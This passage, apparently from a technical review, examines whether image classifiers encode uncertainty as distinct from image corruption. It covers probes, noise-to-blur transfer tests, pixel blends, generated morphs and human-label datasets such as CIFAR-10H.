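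If a researcher defines the regions in a network's own feature space and the difference persists on new images, the network's features contain information about its mistakes that is missing from its confidence. On corrupted images, the regions might simply separate mildly damaged images from severely damaged ones, so researchers should run this test, too, at one severity at a time.

Calibration measurements on corrupted images can show that a network contains information about whether its answers are correct, but not whether it uses that information to set its confidence. Testing this requires an intervention. A researcher first finds an internal quantity that might represent uncertainty, usually by training a probe on the network's activations. The researcher can then change that quantity without changing the top-ranked class and check whether the network's confidence moves by the predicted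 amount. The quantity should also respond to uncertainty that isn't caused by image damage, as in a sharp photograph of an animal that could be a husky or a wolf.

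## Can a probe trained on corrupted images tell uncertainty from corruption?

A probe is a small model that predicts a quantity from another network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's features to predict an image's class. Such a probe measures how well a linear rule can separate the classes at that layer, but it does not show whether the rest of the network uses the features in the same way.

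In the search for uncertainty, the probe usually predicts whether the classifier's answer is right:

1. Run labelled images through a trained classifier and leave its weights unchanged.
2. Record each image's features, and note whether the classifier answered correctly.
3. Train the probe to predict "right" or "wrong" from the features.
4. Test the probe on new images.

Joung, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Probing Network Decisions*, did this with four sets of clean images. Their probe, a three-layer network, used the features just before the classifier's output layer. The area under the ROC curve was 0.98 for handwritten digits and between 0.84 and 0.86 for the other three sets. Softmax entropy was lower for images that the probe predicted the classifier would get right, and Joung and colleagues took this as evidence that the probe detects uncertainty. But the probe and the output layer use the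 same features, and the outputs of both are related to correctness, so some agreement is expected whatever the probe relies on. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the probe when mistakes are rare. On pictures of clothing, the probe was right 92.3 per cent of the time, but always predicting that the classifier was right would have scored 92.9 per cent.

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) describes a related method, ConfidNet, a small network that takes the classifier's late-layer features as input and predicts the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. That probability is close to zero for a confident mistake, so an accurate prediction would expose the mistake.

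When images are corrupted, the probe can predict the classifier's errors by detecting the corruption, which is easier than detecting uncertainty. Suppose half of the probe's training images are clean and the classifier is right on 95 per cent of them, while the other half are noisy and it is right on 60 per cent. A probe that only recognised noise would reach an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 on the whole set. On the noisy images alone it would score 0.50, like the severity detector described earlier.

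Vision models carry the information that such a shortcut needs. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) used linear classifiers to predict an image's JPEG quality, sharpening and resizing from the fixed features of vision models, as well as camera settings such as exposure time and ISO, which is closely tied to pixel noise. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) found that these traces also influence which images a model represents as similar. *DARDA* (2024) trained a separate network to extract the corruption from an image, and the network's outputs clustered by corruption type and severity, even for types it had not trained on. That network is not a classifier, so the clusters show only that corruption is easy to extract when a network is trained to do so.

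### One signal, two explanations

Lippl and colleagues call the general problem representational indeterminacy: a code for uncertainty and a code for its cause can fit the same data. With a single corruption, the problem is easy to state exactly. Let $c$ be the strength of the noise, and suppose that uncertainty $u = g(c)$ always rises with it. If a unit's activity is some function $h$ of uncertainty, then

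$$r = h(u) = h(g(c))$$

The activity is therefore also a function of the noise. The reverse holds too, because $c$ can be calculated from $u$. Adding more images at more noise levels would not help the probe tell uncertainty from corruption.

Holding the cause of uncertainty constant may not be enough to distinguish a signal of uncertainty from a signal of its cause. In 2020, Edgar Walker and three co-authors reported that, in monkeys judging striped patterns, activity in the primary visual cortex carried information about how uncertain the monkey was, even among trials with the same contrast. Lippl and colleagues object that only the contrast on the screen was constant, and the monkey's own estimate of it could still vary from trial to trial. If the visual cortex encoded that estimate, a later brain area could use it to work out the uncertainty, and the recordings would look the same.

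In their later review, Walker and colleagues call this kind of test elegant but warn that attention and other internal processes could still confound it. The test does rule out on-screen contrast as the explanation.

The objection about estimated contrast also applies to image classifiers. Even when researchers compare only images of one corruption severity, the network's internal measure of noise can vary between images and correlate with its mistakes.

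### Four criteria for a signal of uncertainty

Walker and colleagues set out four criteria that neuroscientists use when they claim that brain activity represents something. The last column applies them to a classifier.

| Criterion | Requirement | Possible test on a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The signal changes with uncertainty | Raise the severity of a corruption |
| Specificity | It still follows uncertainty when a possible confound stays fixed | Keep the noise fixed and vary how ambiguous the pictures are |
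| Invariance | It stays the same when something else changes but uncertainty does not | Compare noise and blur that leave equal uncertainty |
| Functionality | It affects behaviour | Change the signal and see whether confidence changes |

Most tests with corrupted images measure only sensitivity, so a noise detector can pass them. Testing specificity requires at least two ways of making the answer uncertain. In one experiment that Walker and colleagues describe, people judged the direction of moving dots. The researchers varied both the strength of the motion and its distance from the boundary between the two answers. The brain signal tracked uncertainty even when either one was held fixed, so neither alone could explain the signal.

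All four criteria are matters of degree. Functionality is easier to test in a network than in a brain, because an experimenter can set any activation to any value. But functionality cannot replace the other three criteria, because a network might well lower its confidence in response to a noise detector.

Lippl and colleagues base their own test on invariance. A signal has source invariance if different causes that produce the same uncertainty also produce the same activity. The signal should also be specific to one question, so uncertainty about an animal's species, for example, should not change the signal for uncertainty about its position. Each additional cause tested strengthens the case, especially if the causes have little else in common, but no fixed number is enough. Gaussian and impulse noise would make a weaker pair than noise and occlusion.

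### From noise to blur

Cross-decoding tests source invariance by training a probe on one cause of uncertainty and testing it on another. Suppose a probe is trained on images with several levels of pixel noise. At the level where the classifier gets 60 per cent of images right, the probe's predicted accuracy also averages 60 per cent. The experimenter then blurs clean images until the classifier again gets 60 per cent right, and applies the probe without retraining it.

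| What the probe reads | Mean prediction on blurred images | Area under the ROC curve among them |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | About 60% | Above 0.50 |
| Pixel noise | About 95%, as for clean images | About 0.50 |
| Unfamiliarity | Below 95%, possibly 60% | Above 0.50 if stranger images are harder |

The test clearly separates the first two rows. The third is harder to rule out, and there is evidence that it matters. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) measured how far an image's features lay from those of correctly classified training images, and combined this distance with softmax confidence to predict mistakes. On synthetic corruptions, comparing an image with the training set as a whole was enough. On natural changes, such as artistic renditions of objects, that comparison could mislead, and only the distance from training images of the predicted class remained reliable.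 A probe that measures only how unusual an image is can therefore appear to measure uncertainty when it is tested on corrupted images. A sharp photograph of an ambiguous animal would be a useful third test, because a classifier can be uncertain about it even when the image is not unusual.

A failed transfer is also open to more than one reading. Imagine that the classifier has two internal units. Unit A measures noise and unit B measures uncertainty, and on noisy images both rise from 0 to 1 together. A linear probe could then learn

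$$\text{predicted accuracy} = 0.95 - 0.70\,\big(wA + (1-w)B\big)$$

with any weight $w$ between 0 and 1, because $A$ and $B$ are equal on every training image. At the 60 per cent level both are 0.5. On the matched blurred images, $B$ is still 0.5 but $A$ is 0.

| Weight on the noise unit | Prediction under noise | Prediction under blur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 95% |

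The three probes fit the noisy images equally well, but the third fails on blur even though the network contains a perfect signal of uncertainty. Failure to transfer is therefore stronger evidence against the probe than against the network.

Training on several corruptions would make unit A less useful, but the probe could then learn a separate detector for each corruption. The fair test is on a corruption left out of its training, preferably along with its whole family, such as all the blurs. The probe can also transfer poorly when the classifier favours different classes under different corruptions. If noise pushes answers towards "frog" and blur towards "cat", a probe trained on noise could learn that "frog" is usually wrong, which would help little under blur.

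### Why equal accuracy is not equal uncertainty

Matching the two corruptions at 60 per cent accuracy is practical, because it needs only the labels. Lippl and colleagues suggest the error rate as a target for the probe. But there are at least two ways that corruptions with equal accuracy can differ in uncertainty.

Accuracy doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose there are ten classes and an ideal observer gives the most likely one 60 per cent. If blur leaves only one alternative, such as cat instead of dog, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If noise spreads the other 40 per cent evenly over nine classes, the entropy is 2.24 bits. A probe that tracked entropy perfectly would give different readings for the blurred and noisy images, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it was tracking the corruption.

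The network's mistakes may also have different causes. In the one-feature classifier, adding 1 to every feature lowered accuracy to 73.9 per cent without losing any information. Random noise of variance 1.44 would lower accuracy by the same amount, but no classifier could then do better, so an ideal observer would be more uncertain only with the noise. The match is therefore good if the probe is meant to predict the network's own mistakes, but poor if it is meant to measure how uncertain the image leaves the answer.

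People's answers could improve the match, because they show which classes remain plausible for each picture. With artificial images, the experimenter could match the exact class probabilities instead.

### Results from image models

Several studies have tested learned confidence scores on corrupted images, though not in this way. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) included two such scores, ConfidNet and a method by DeVries and Taylor, and its corrupted test sets covered fifteen corruptions at five severities. The table gives the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all confidence thresholds, so lower is better.

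| Score | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.6% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 28.9% |
| Softmax confidence with dropout | 0.5% | 8.1% | 6.7% | 26.9% |
| ConfidNet | 0.5% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 29.0% |
| DeVries and Taylor | 0.5% | 9.8% | 9.1% | 32.7% |

ConfidNet did slightly better than plain softmax confidence on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but not on CIFAR-100, and dropout did better than both learned scores. Part of dropout's advantage comes from making the classifier itself more accurate, which also improves results on this measure. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that in careful evaluations, elaborate scores have rarely beaten simple ones at detecting mistakes. The averages in the table combine all the corruptions, so they cannot show whether a score that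 works under noise fails under blur.

The closest thing to a test across sources comes from models that answer questions about text in pictures. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, trained probes on ordinary pictures to predict when such a model's answer would be wrong. They then tested the probes in four new situations:

- white boxes covered the text
- Gaussian noise degraded the picture (they call this condition blur)
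- the question asked about text that did not exist
- the model's answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure"

On average, the probes correctly accepted or rejected answers 82.5 per cent of the time. Yao and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned a general signal of uncertainty. The range of situations is a strength, since a noise detector would not respond to an impossible question.

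But the score depends on how often the model is wrong. If 85 per cent of its answers are wrong, a probe that rejects everything scores 85 per cent. Yao and colleagues did not match the models' accuracy across the situations, and in 13 of 16 comparisons the probes scored higher in the new situations than on the kind of pictures they had trained on. More frequent mistakes by the models could explain that. The probes that read the models' hidden states averaged only 63 per cent for one model and 59 per cent for the other when tested on three other collections of unaltered pictures and videos.

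A different design rules out differences in image statistics by keeping the images the same and changing only the question. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) did this with a video model, but its probe detects whether the evidence needed to answer has appeared, which is not the same as uncertainty about a class.

No published study seems to train a probe on one corruption and test it on another at matched accuracy in an ordinary image classifier. The experiment would require few resources. ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions would give 210 pairings of a training corruption with a different test corruption, and researchers could adjust the strength of each corruption to match accuracy.

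### Networks with a known correct answer

Stricter tests exist for much simpler networks, whose correct uncertainty researchers can calculate. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, argued that ordinary networks come to encode uncertainty without any training to do so. In one of their tasks, cue combination, two groups of simulated neurons give noisy readings of the same quantity, and the network has to estimate it. If the readings are $s_1$ and $s_2$, with bell-shaped errors of variance $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the best estimate gives more weight to the more reliable one:

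$$\hat{s} = \frac{s_1/\sigma_1^2 + s_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

The reliability of each group varied from trial to trial. The network's training targets included the true value but not how uncertain it should have been, yet its estimates came close to the best possible. In one test, Orhan and Ma trained a network on 50 examples in which both groups were equally reliable. It then weighted groups of unequal reliability sensibly, with errors 10.9 per cent larger than the optimum.

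A good estimate does not prove that the network also encodes the width of the posterior, the probability distribution over possible answers, so Orhan and Ma added a transfer test. They froze the trained hidden layer, connected it to a new network with a third group of neurons, and trained the new parts to combine the information from all three groups. Suppose the first two groups together suggest 10 and the third suggests 16 with a variance of 2. The best combined answer is 12 if the variance of the first estimate is 1, and 14 if it is 4. The new network can answer correctly in both cases only if the frozen layer passes on information about the width. It performed almost optimally, and Orhan and Ma concluded that the layer had largely preserved this information.

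Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) point out in *When sufficiency is insufficient* that a layer that merely copied its inputs would pass the same test. The inputs contain everything needed to calculate the width, and the new parts of the network could do the calculation. Likewise, a powerful enough image probe could in principle work out the uncertainty from the pixels alone.

They therefore add a second requirement. The layer must contain enough information to recover the posterior, and it must discard input information that does not affect the posterior. They tested this on three tasks:

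- cue combination, as above
- coordinate transformation, in which each group reads a different quantity and the network estimates their sum
- Kalman filtering, in which a network with memory follows a changing quantity through a series of noisy measurements

Kalburge and Lengyel trained two probes on each trained network's hidden layer, one to recover the exact posterior and one to reconstruct the inputs. Both probes were flexible nonlinear networks, so a failure would be unlikely to come from a weak probe. They compared the results with two artificial benchmarks, one that copied the inputs and one that encoded only the posterior.

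| Hidden layer | Recovery of the posterior | Recovery of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the inputs | Good | Good |
| Code for the posterior only | Good | Poor |
| Trained network, first two tasks | Satisfactory | About as good as from the copy |
| Trained network, Kalman filtering | Considerably worse than from either benchmark | Better than from an ideal filter |

The networks had solved the first two tasks by rearranging their inputs rather than reducing them to a posterior. For Kalman filtering, Kalburge and Lengyel shrank the hidden layer from 13 units to 5, which should have forced the network to keep only the relevant information. It still encoded uncertainty no better than a copying network.

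One exception shows that discarding information is not enough either. When a cue combination network trained only on the two lowest reliability levels was given higher ones, it gradually discarded input information, but it also lost the uncertainty and behaved as if every estimate were equally uncertain.

These small networks solved synthetic tasks, and none classified images. Kalburge and Lengyel avoided images because nobody knows the correct posterior for a photograph. Training also rewarded only accurate estimates, so it put little pressure on the networks to represent uncertainty. An image classifier's cross-entropy loss, by contrast, rewards accurate class probabilities, at least on images like those in the training set. The negative result shows that good performance does not guarantee that a network represents uncertainty, but it may not carry over to image classifiers.

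### How much source information may remain?

The second requirement is arguably too strict. A robot that could either clean its lens or switch on a lamp would need to know whether blur or darkness had made a picture unclear. A network that discarded this information would be less useful, and representing uncertainty doesn't seem to require discarding it. If the requirement applied to every layer of a vision model, the camera traces described in *Invisible Shortcuts* would be enough to make the model fail.

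Kalburge and Lengyel accept part of this. They distinguish two forms of the criterion. The strong form requires the layer to irreversibly discard everything except the posterior. The weak form allows other information to remain as long as a linear readout can pick out the posterior and ignore the rest. The layer in the two-unit example fails the strong form because unit A reveals the noise, but it passes the weak form because a readout can use unit B alone. Lippl and colleagues similarly allow a group of neurons to represent both uncertainty and its source.

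The weak form seems the fairer standard for an image classifier, but the networks that Kalburge and Lengyel tested do not convincingly meet it either. In cue combination, the trained networks passed, but so did the copy of the inputs, because that task makes the posterior easy to read from the inputs. In coordinate transformation, the posterior was easier to read linearly from the trained networks than from the copy, but the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes was not significantly different from the gap in untrained networks. In Kalman filtering, the trained networks showed little sign of a usable linear code.

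The weak form of the requirement allows the layer to reveal whether an image is noisy or blurred, but the probe's output should not reveal this when the two sets of images are equally uncertain. Meeting this weaker requirement would still be useful. Two corruptions at five strengths each can occur in 25 combinations, and a later stage of processing that received only their strengths would have to learn a response to each combination. With a common signal of uncertainty, it could learn one response for all of them.

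The copying network also suggests a control, which is to train the same linear probe on raw pixels and on the features of an untrained network. If those probes transferred from noise to blur as well as the probe on the trained classifier, the transfer would not be evidence that the classifier had learned a signal of uncertainty.

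## Are blends and morphs of two classes a cleaner manipulation?

Sharp pictures that could show either of two animals would help to test a probe, but they are rare in ordinary collections, so researchers make them. They choose two classes, such as cat and dog, and decide how much of each goes into the image. In principle this gives them direct control over the class evidence, which a severity level does not. Ambiguous images come in several kinds:

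- A pixel blend averages two images pixel by pixel in a chosen ratio, such as 60 per cent cat and 40 per cent dog.
- A morph is a single new picture that an image generator produces from a point between two classes in its internal representation.
- A naturally ambiguous image needs no mixing. It might be a photograph of a distant animal that some people call a deer and others a horse.

Generators can also imitate natural ambiguity. *HumblePRM* (2026), which trains vision-language models to withhold judgement when an image is unclear, uses photorealistic scenes such as pills that could be harmless supplements or illegal drugs. An image counts as ambiguous only if no visible detail shows which interpretation is correct. The images come from three generators in rotation, so a model cannot recognise the ambiguous ones by a single generator's style. Unambiguous comparison images should also come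 from these generators, because generated images may share traits that photographs lack.

### Ambiguous images and images that confuse one network

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero given that image. This depends on how the data arise, not on any network. A network's decision boundary consists of the images at which that network switches from one class to another. If the network is poorly trained, these may include pictures that everyone recognises as cats, to which the softmax assigns 50 per cent cat and 50 per cent dog.

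Weiss and colleagues checked how often the two coincide by running an ordinary classifier on the 10,000 MNIST test digits and inspecting the 300 with the highest softmax entropy. They judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. Some of the others were barely digits, and some were clear digits on which the network was still uncertain.

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed people images near classifiers' decision boundaries. They guided an image generator to produce digits that either had two equally probable labels under one classifier or received different, confident labels from two classifiers. After exclusions, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images. People disagreed about more than half of the images, but the entropy of a VGG network's output had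 a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the entropy of people's answers. Further training on such answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

The human entropies are rough estimates, based on about six answers per image. That cannot explain the correlation of 0.08, because equally rough estimates later gave a correlation of 0.74. The way the images were made may partly explain it, since using network outputs to guide their creation probably narrows the range of entropies among the images.

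Choosing test images by a network's own entropy is also circular if the purpose is to find out whether entropy measures uncertainty. Weiss and colleagues make this objection to an earlier dataset, AmbiguousMNIST, whose makers used uncertainty scores to filter generated digits. Even after filtering, 37 per cent of its images are labelled with only one digit.

### What averaging does to a picture

Pixel blends avoid this circularity, because the experimenter sets the ratio without consulting a network. But averaging changes more than the class evidence. Suppose two images have the same contrast, measured as the standard deviation of their brightness, and their pixels are uncorrelated. A blend that takes a share $\lambda$ from one image and $1-\lambda$ from the other keeps this fraction of the contrast:

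$$\sqrt{\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2}$$

The last column of the table gives the entropy of the class probabilities if they were equal to the ratio.

| Ratio | Contrast kept | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 90 to 10 | 91% | 0.47 bits |
| 75 to 25 | 79% | 0.81 bits |
| 50 to 50 | 71% | 1 bit |

Contrast is lowest at the 50/50 blend, where ambiguity should be greatest. A unit that responded only to low contrast would therefore peak there, just as a signal of uncertainty would. Lower contrast may also raise softmax entropy by shrinking the logits.

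An experimenter can restore the lost 29 per cent by stretching brightness values by a factor of 1.41, although this pushes some pixels past black or white. The blend still looks like a double exposure, with the outline of a dog showing through the fur of a cat. Few photographs look like this, so a blend is unfamiliar as well as ambiguous. Networks trained with mixup are an exception, because this widely used method trains them on blends and mixes the labels in the same ratio.

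A simple control is to blend two images of the same class in the same ratio. A 50/50 blend of two cat images loses contrast and looks like a double exposure, just as a cat-dog blend does, but the correct answer is still "cat". Suppose softmax entropy averages 0.1 for intact cat images, 0.5 for blends of two cats and 0.8 for blends of a cat and a dog. If the two effects are additive, blending itself accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7 rise, and competition between cat and dog accounts for at most 0.3.

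For this to work, the experimenter should choose cat pairs and cat-dog pairs with similar pixel correlations, or equalise the contrast after blending. Photographs of the same class may resemble each other more than photographs of different classes, and a 50/50 blend keeps more contrast when its two images are correlated: 77 per cent at a pixel correlation of 0.2, compared with 71 per cent at zero.

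### What people see in a blend

A 50/50 blend of two images does not necessarily contain equal evidence for both classes. In *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018) averaged pairs of ImageNet pictures with equal weight. Three hundred people viewed blends for a tenth of a second each and typed what they had seen. They named only one of the two pictures in 70.5 per cent of trials, neither in 23.2 per cent, and both in 6.0 per cent. Judged by its five most probable classes, the network VGG-19 similarly recognised only one picture in 76.5 per cent of the blends.

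People chose the picture with the stronger edges 74.0 per cent of the time, and the network chose it 77.2 per cent of the time. Many viewers therefore see a 50/50 blend of a crisp bicycle and a soft-edged sheep as a bicycle.

These results also make pooled answers harder to interpret. If half the viewers see only a cat and the other half only a dog, their combined answers have an entropy of 1 bit, even though no viewer was uncertain. Asking each person for a confidence rating would distinguish this kind of disagreement from individual uncertainty.

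Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, did ask for confidence. They showed 81 people blends of CIFAR-10 pictures, told them which two classes each contained, and asked them to judge the ratio. There were 2,070 blends at five ratios. The median judgement was close to the truth at 50/50 and followed an S-shaped curve at the other ratios instead of a straight line. For individual blends, the average judgement could be far off:

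| Blend | Actual ratio | Judged ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and cat | 50 to 50 | 99 to 1 |
| Car and bird | 50 to 50 | 87 to 13 |
| Dog and aeroplane | 25 to 75 | 42 to 58 |

People's average confidence fell from 0.79 for 90/10 blends to 0.63 for 50/50 blends. They were rating their confidence in the ratio, not in a class, so the fall is not direct evidence of the expected rise in class uncertainty. The ratings also varied widely between people (standard deviation about 0.2).

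In another experiment by Collins and colleagues, 70 people picked the blend they thought others would see as an even mixture. Across all 249 pairs of pictures, the choices centred on the true midpoint, but for 101 pairs the average choice was off by at least 15 percentage points under at least one method of presenting the blends. Only nine pairs were off by that much under every method, so some of the disagreement comes from the method or from who took part.

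A blend's mixing ratio is not a class probability, even if everyone perceives it correctly. If the correct label for a blend of 60 per cent cat and 40 per cent dog is the class with the larger share, an observer who can measure the ratio is certain that the answer is "cat". If the experimenter draws the label at random, with a 60 per cent chance of "cat", the correct probability of "cat" is 60 per cent. If both answers count as correct, the observer has nothing to be uncertain about. Experimenters have to choose one of these rules before they can say how uncertain a network should be.

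### Photographs that people disagree about

Naturally ambiguous pictures avoid the double-exposure effect of blends. The largest source of such pictures is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) describe in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10. Each of 2,571 people sorted 200 pictures into the ten classes, with no time limit. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials, and the researchers excluded 14 people who got too many of these wrong.

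Networks trained on ordinary labels do not reproduce the spread of people's answers well, even when they usually agree with people about the most likely class. Peterson and colleagues measured the mismatch by cross-entropy, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the classes that people chose. For a VGG network, the results were:

| Training | Cross-entropy with people's answers |
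|---|---|
| Original training | 0.71 |
| Further training with ordinary labels | 0.54 |
| Further training with mixup blends | 0.47 |
| Further training with people's answers | 0.34 |

Training on blends brought the network closer to people, but not as close as training on people's answers did. Peterson and colleagues point out that mixup treats every pair of classes alike, although a cat resembles a dog more than a truck.

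CIFAR-10H has its own drawback as a test of internal signals because no experimenter assigned the ambiguity. The pictures that people disagree about may also be darker, lower in contrast or more oddly cropped than the rest, so ambiguity may still be correlated with these confounds. Some of the disagreement must also come from the low resolution, which Peterson and colleagues welcomed because it made people's answers vary. An experimenter can reduce the problem by comparing ambiguous and clear pictures with similar contrast and detail. The 10,000 pictures should provide enough matches, though unmeasured differences will remain.

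### Morphs between two classes

A generated morph should combine the strengths of both approaches, with a single coherent object and a degree of ambiguity that the experimenter chooses. AmbiGuess, the method that Weiss and colleagues developed, works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, on only two classes. In an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, the path from 0 to 7 may run through a region of 4s.
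2. During training, push the compressed images of the two classes into separate clusters on a two-dimensional map, with a gap between them.
3. Pick points in the gap and turn them back into images.
4. Use a second network, trained alongside the autoencoder, to estimate the probability of each class at that point. Keep a test image only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

They applied this to the MNIST digits and the Fashion-MNIST clothes, and produced 10,000 test morphs for each dataset. For every pair of classes, they trained 20 autoencoders and discarded those that failed checks on ordinary images.

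The label of a morph describes its position on the map, which need not match what a viewer sees. Suppose the clusters are bell-shaped, with centres at −3 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The centres are 6 units apart, but by Bayes' rule the two class probabilities are within 0.25 of each other only in a strip 0.17 units wide. Researchers choose the spacing of the clusters, and that choice helps determine which pictures count as ambiguous.

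Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 morphs from each set. They found few bad ones among the digits, but one was a plain 0 containing a barely visible line, which was enough to give the class 1 a high probability. Few garments have a natural intermediate, and most of the clothing morphs they discuss looked like two items laid over each other, so morphing can also produce double exposures. They did not test the images on other people, which they leave to future work.

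*Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) compared people with classifiers on a more advanced kind of morph, a series of generated images that moves gradually from one concept to another, such as from duck to rabbit. The classifiers switched from one answer to the other at a different point than people did, and not at the midpoint of the series. The results also depended on the guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely the image generator follows its instructions. So the halfway setting of a morph, like a 50/50 blend, doesn't guarantee that the evidence for the two classes is balanced, and experimenters still have to measure where it balances.

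Weiss and colleagues also checked how networks respond to their morphs. The table shows averages over four network designs.

| Test images | Training images | Intended pair ranked as top two | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphed digits | Ordinary and morphed | 95% | 1.22 |
| Morphed digits | Ordinary only | 32% | 0.73 |
| Morphed clothes | Ordinary and morphed | 87% | 1.33 |
| Morphed clothes | Ordinary only | 14% | 1.05 |

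Networks that had never seen morphs seldom split their probability between the two intended classes. Morphs were off-distribution inputs for these networks, much as noisy photographs are for a network trained on clean ones. After training on morphs, the networks nearly always ranked the intended pair on top. But their entropy still exceeded the maximum for two classes, which is 1 bit, or 0.69 with natural logarithms, so they must also have given some probability to other classes.

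### Detectors of ambiguity and detectors of unfamiliar input

Weiss and colleagues used these morphs to compare 16 methods for flagging doubtful inputs. They used networks trained on both ordinary and morphed images, so that the morphs would be ambiguous but not unfamiliar. The other test sets contained corrupted, adversarial, and invalid images. The invalid images were clothes shown to a digit classifier or digits shown to a clothes classifier. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for separating each type of image from ordinary digits.

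| Method | Ambiguous | Corrupted | Adversarial | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Entropy of an ensemble's average | 0.97 | 0.83 | not tested | 0.84 |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The methods that were best at finding ambiguous images were generally worse at finding the other kinds, and vice versa. On clothes, softmax entropy scored 0.92 for ambiguous images and 0.72 for corrupted ones, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.32 and 0.83. A researcher would therefore rank the Mahalanobis distance above softmax entropy as a measure of uncertainty after testing only on corrupted images, but below it after testing only on ambiguous ones. This is the most direct evidence that corruption and ambiguity are different tests. The pattern has exceptions, such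 as the autoencoder, which was no better than chance at spotting digits among clothes.

A Mahalanobis score of 0.31 is below 0.5, which means that the morphs usually lay closer to the training images than ordinary test digits did. Another method, which estimates how densely the training images fill the space around an input, scored 0.17 on the digits. Reversing its ranking would give 0.83, so it separated morphs from handwritten digits quite well. Every morph came from an autoencoder and every ordinary test digit was handwritten, and the detectors may have responded to that difference. Testing unambiguous digits from the same autoencoders, taken from the centres of the clusters, would show how much of any score depends on it. These digits would serve as a control for morphs, as blends of two cats do for pixel averages.

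### Contrast, blur, noise and blends in one model

Catoni and colleagues found that blurring X-rays hardly changed the widths in a standard variational autoencoder. They also varied contrast and blended digits. In such a model, the width of each hidden variable should equal a fixed starting value, called the prior, when the image contains no information, and should shrink as contrast rises. In the standard model, trained on patches of natural scenes, the width did not fall as contrast rose or return to the prior as contrast approached zero.

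Their remedy, the explaining-away variational autoencoder, adds one hidden variable $s$ that multiplies the whole rebuilt image. The other variables can then describe what the image shows, while $s$ accounts for its overall strength. In a simplified version with a linear decoder, and with the prior width set to 1, the squared width of hidden variable $j$ is

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{1 + s^2 v_j/\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}$$

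where $v_j$ measures how strongly the variable affects the pixels and $\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2$ is the assumed variance of the pixel noise. If $v_j$ equals $\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2$, the width is 0.32 at $s = 3$, 0.89 at $s = 0.5$ and 1 at $s = 0$. Without $s$, this simplified model assigns the same width to every image, which explains why the standard model was so unresponsive.

With the added variable, the widths fell as contrast rose and grew when Catoni and colleagues blurred X-rays or added noise. To test ambiguity between digits, they generated a typical example of each digit, then averaged the examples for each of the 45 pairs pixel by pixel in varying ratios. They call the resulting images morphs, but by the distinction used here they are pixel blends. The new model's uncertainty had a clear peak at an intermediate ratio for 44 of the 45 pairs, while the standard model's had a central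 peak for only 14.

The difference between the models is striking, but the peak has more than one possible explanation. Catoni and colleagues themselves note that blending moves images into regions that the model rarely saw in training. They also derive what determines $s$ in the linear version when the image is well above the noise:

$$s^2(D + \ln s) \propto \|x\|^2 \cos^2(x, \hat{x})$$

Here $D$ is the number of hidden variables, $\|x\|$ is the contrast of the image, and $\hat{x}$ is the closest image the model can build. So $s$ falls and the widths grow when contrast drops or when the image is unlike anything the model can build.

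Loss of contrast alone could create a peak, even without competition between two digits. If a 50/50 blend loses 29 per cent of its contrast and the logarithm hardly matters, $s$ drops from 3 to about 2.1 and the width in the example rises from 0.32 to 0.43. The actual digit models were not linear, and digits overlap, so the real loss of contrast was probably smaller. In a nonlinear model, however, a blend can also be an image that the model cannot build, which would be another possible cause of the peak. Blending two differently written 3s would help to distinguish these effects from ambiguity.

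Catoni and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the hidden variables of each model. Its softmax entropy for intermediate blends was higher with the new model than with the standard one. It was also higher for X-rays and for digits with shuffled pixels, which are unfamiliar but do not lie between two digits. The new variable therefore makes the classifier less confident about many kinds of doubtful input, which is useful in practice but leaves open whether the widths respond to ambiguity itself.

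### One ratio sets both preference and uncertainty

Even if the mixing ratio gave the exact class probabilities and blends looked like ordinary photographs, changing the ratio would still change both the entropy and the lead of cat over dog. If $p$ is the probability of cat, the lead is $2p - 1$, and the entropy also depends on $p$ alone.

| Probability of cat | Lead over dog | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
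| 50% | 0 | 1 bit |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.97 bits |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.81 bits |
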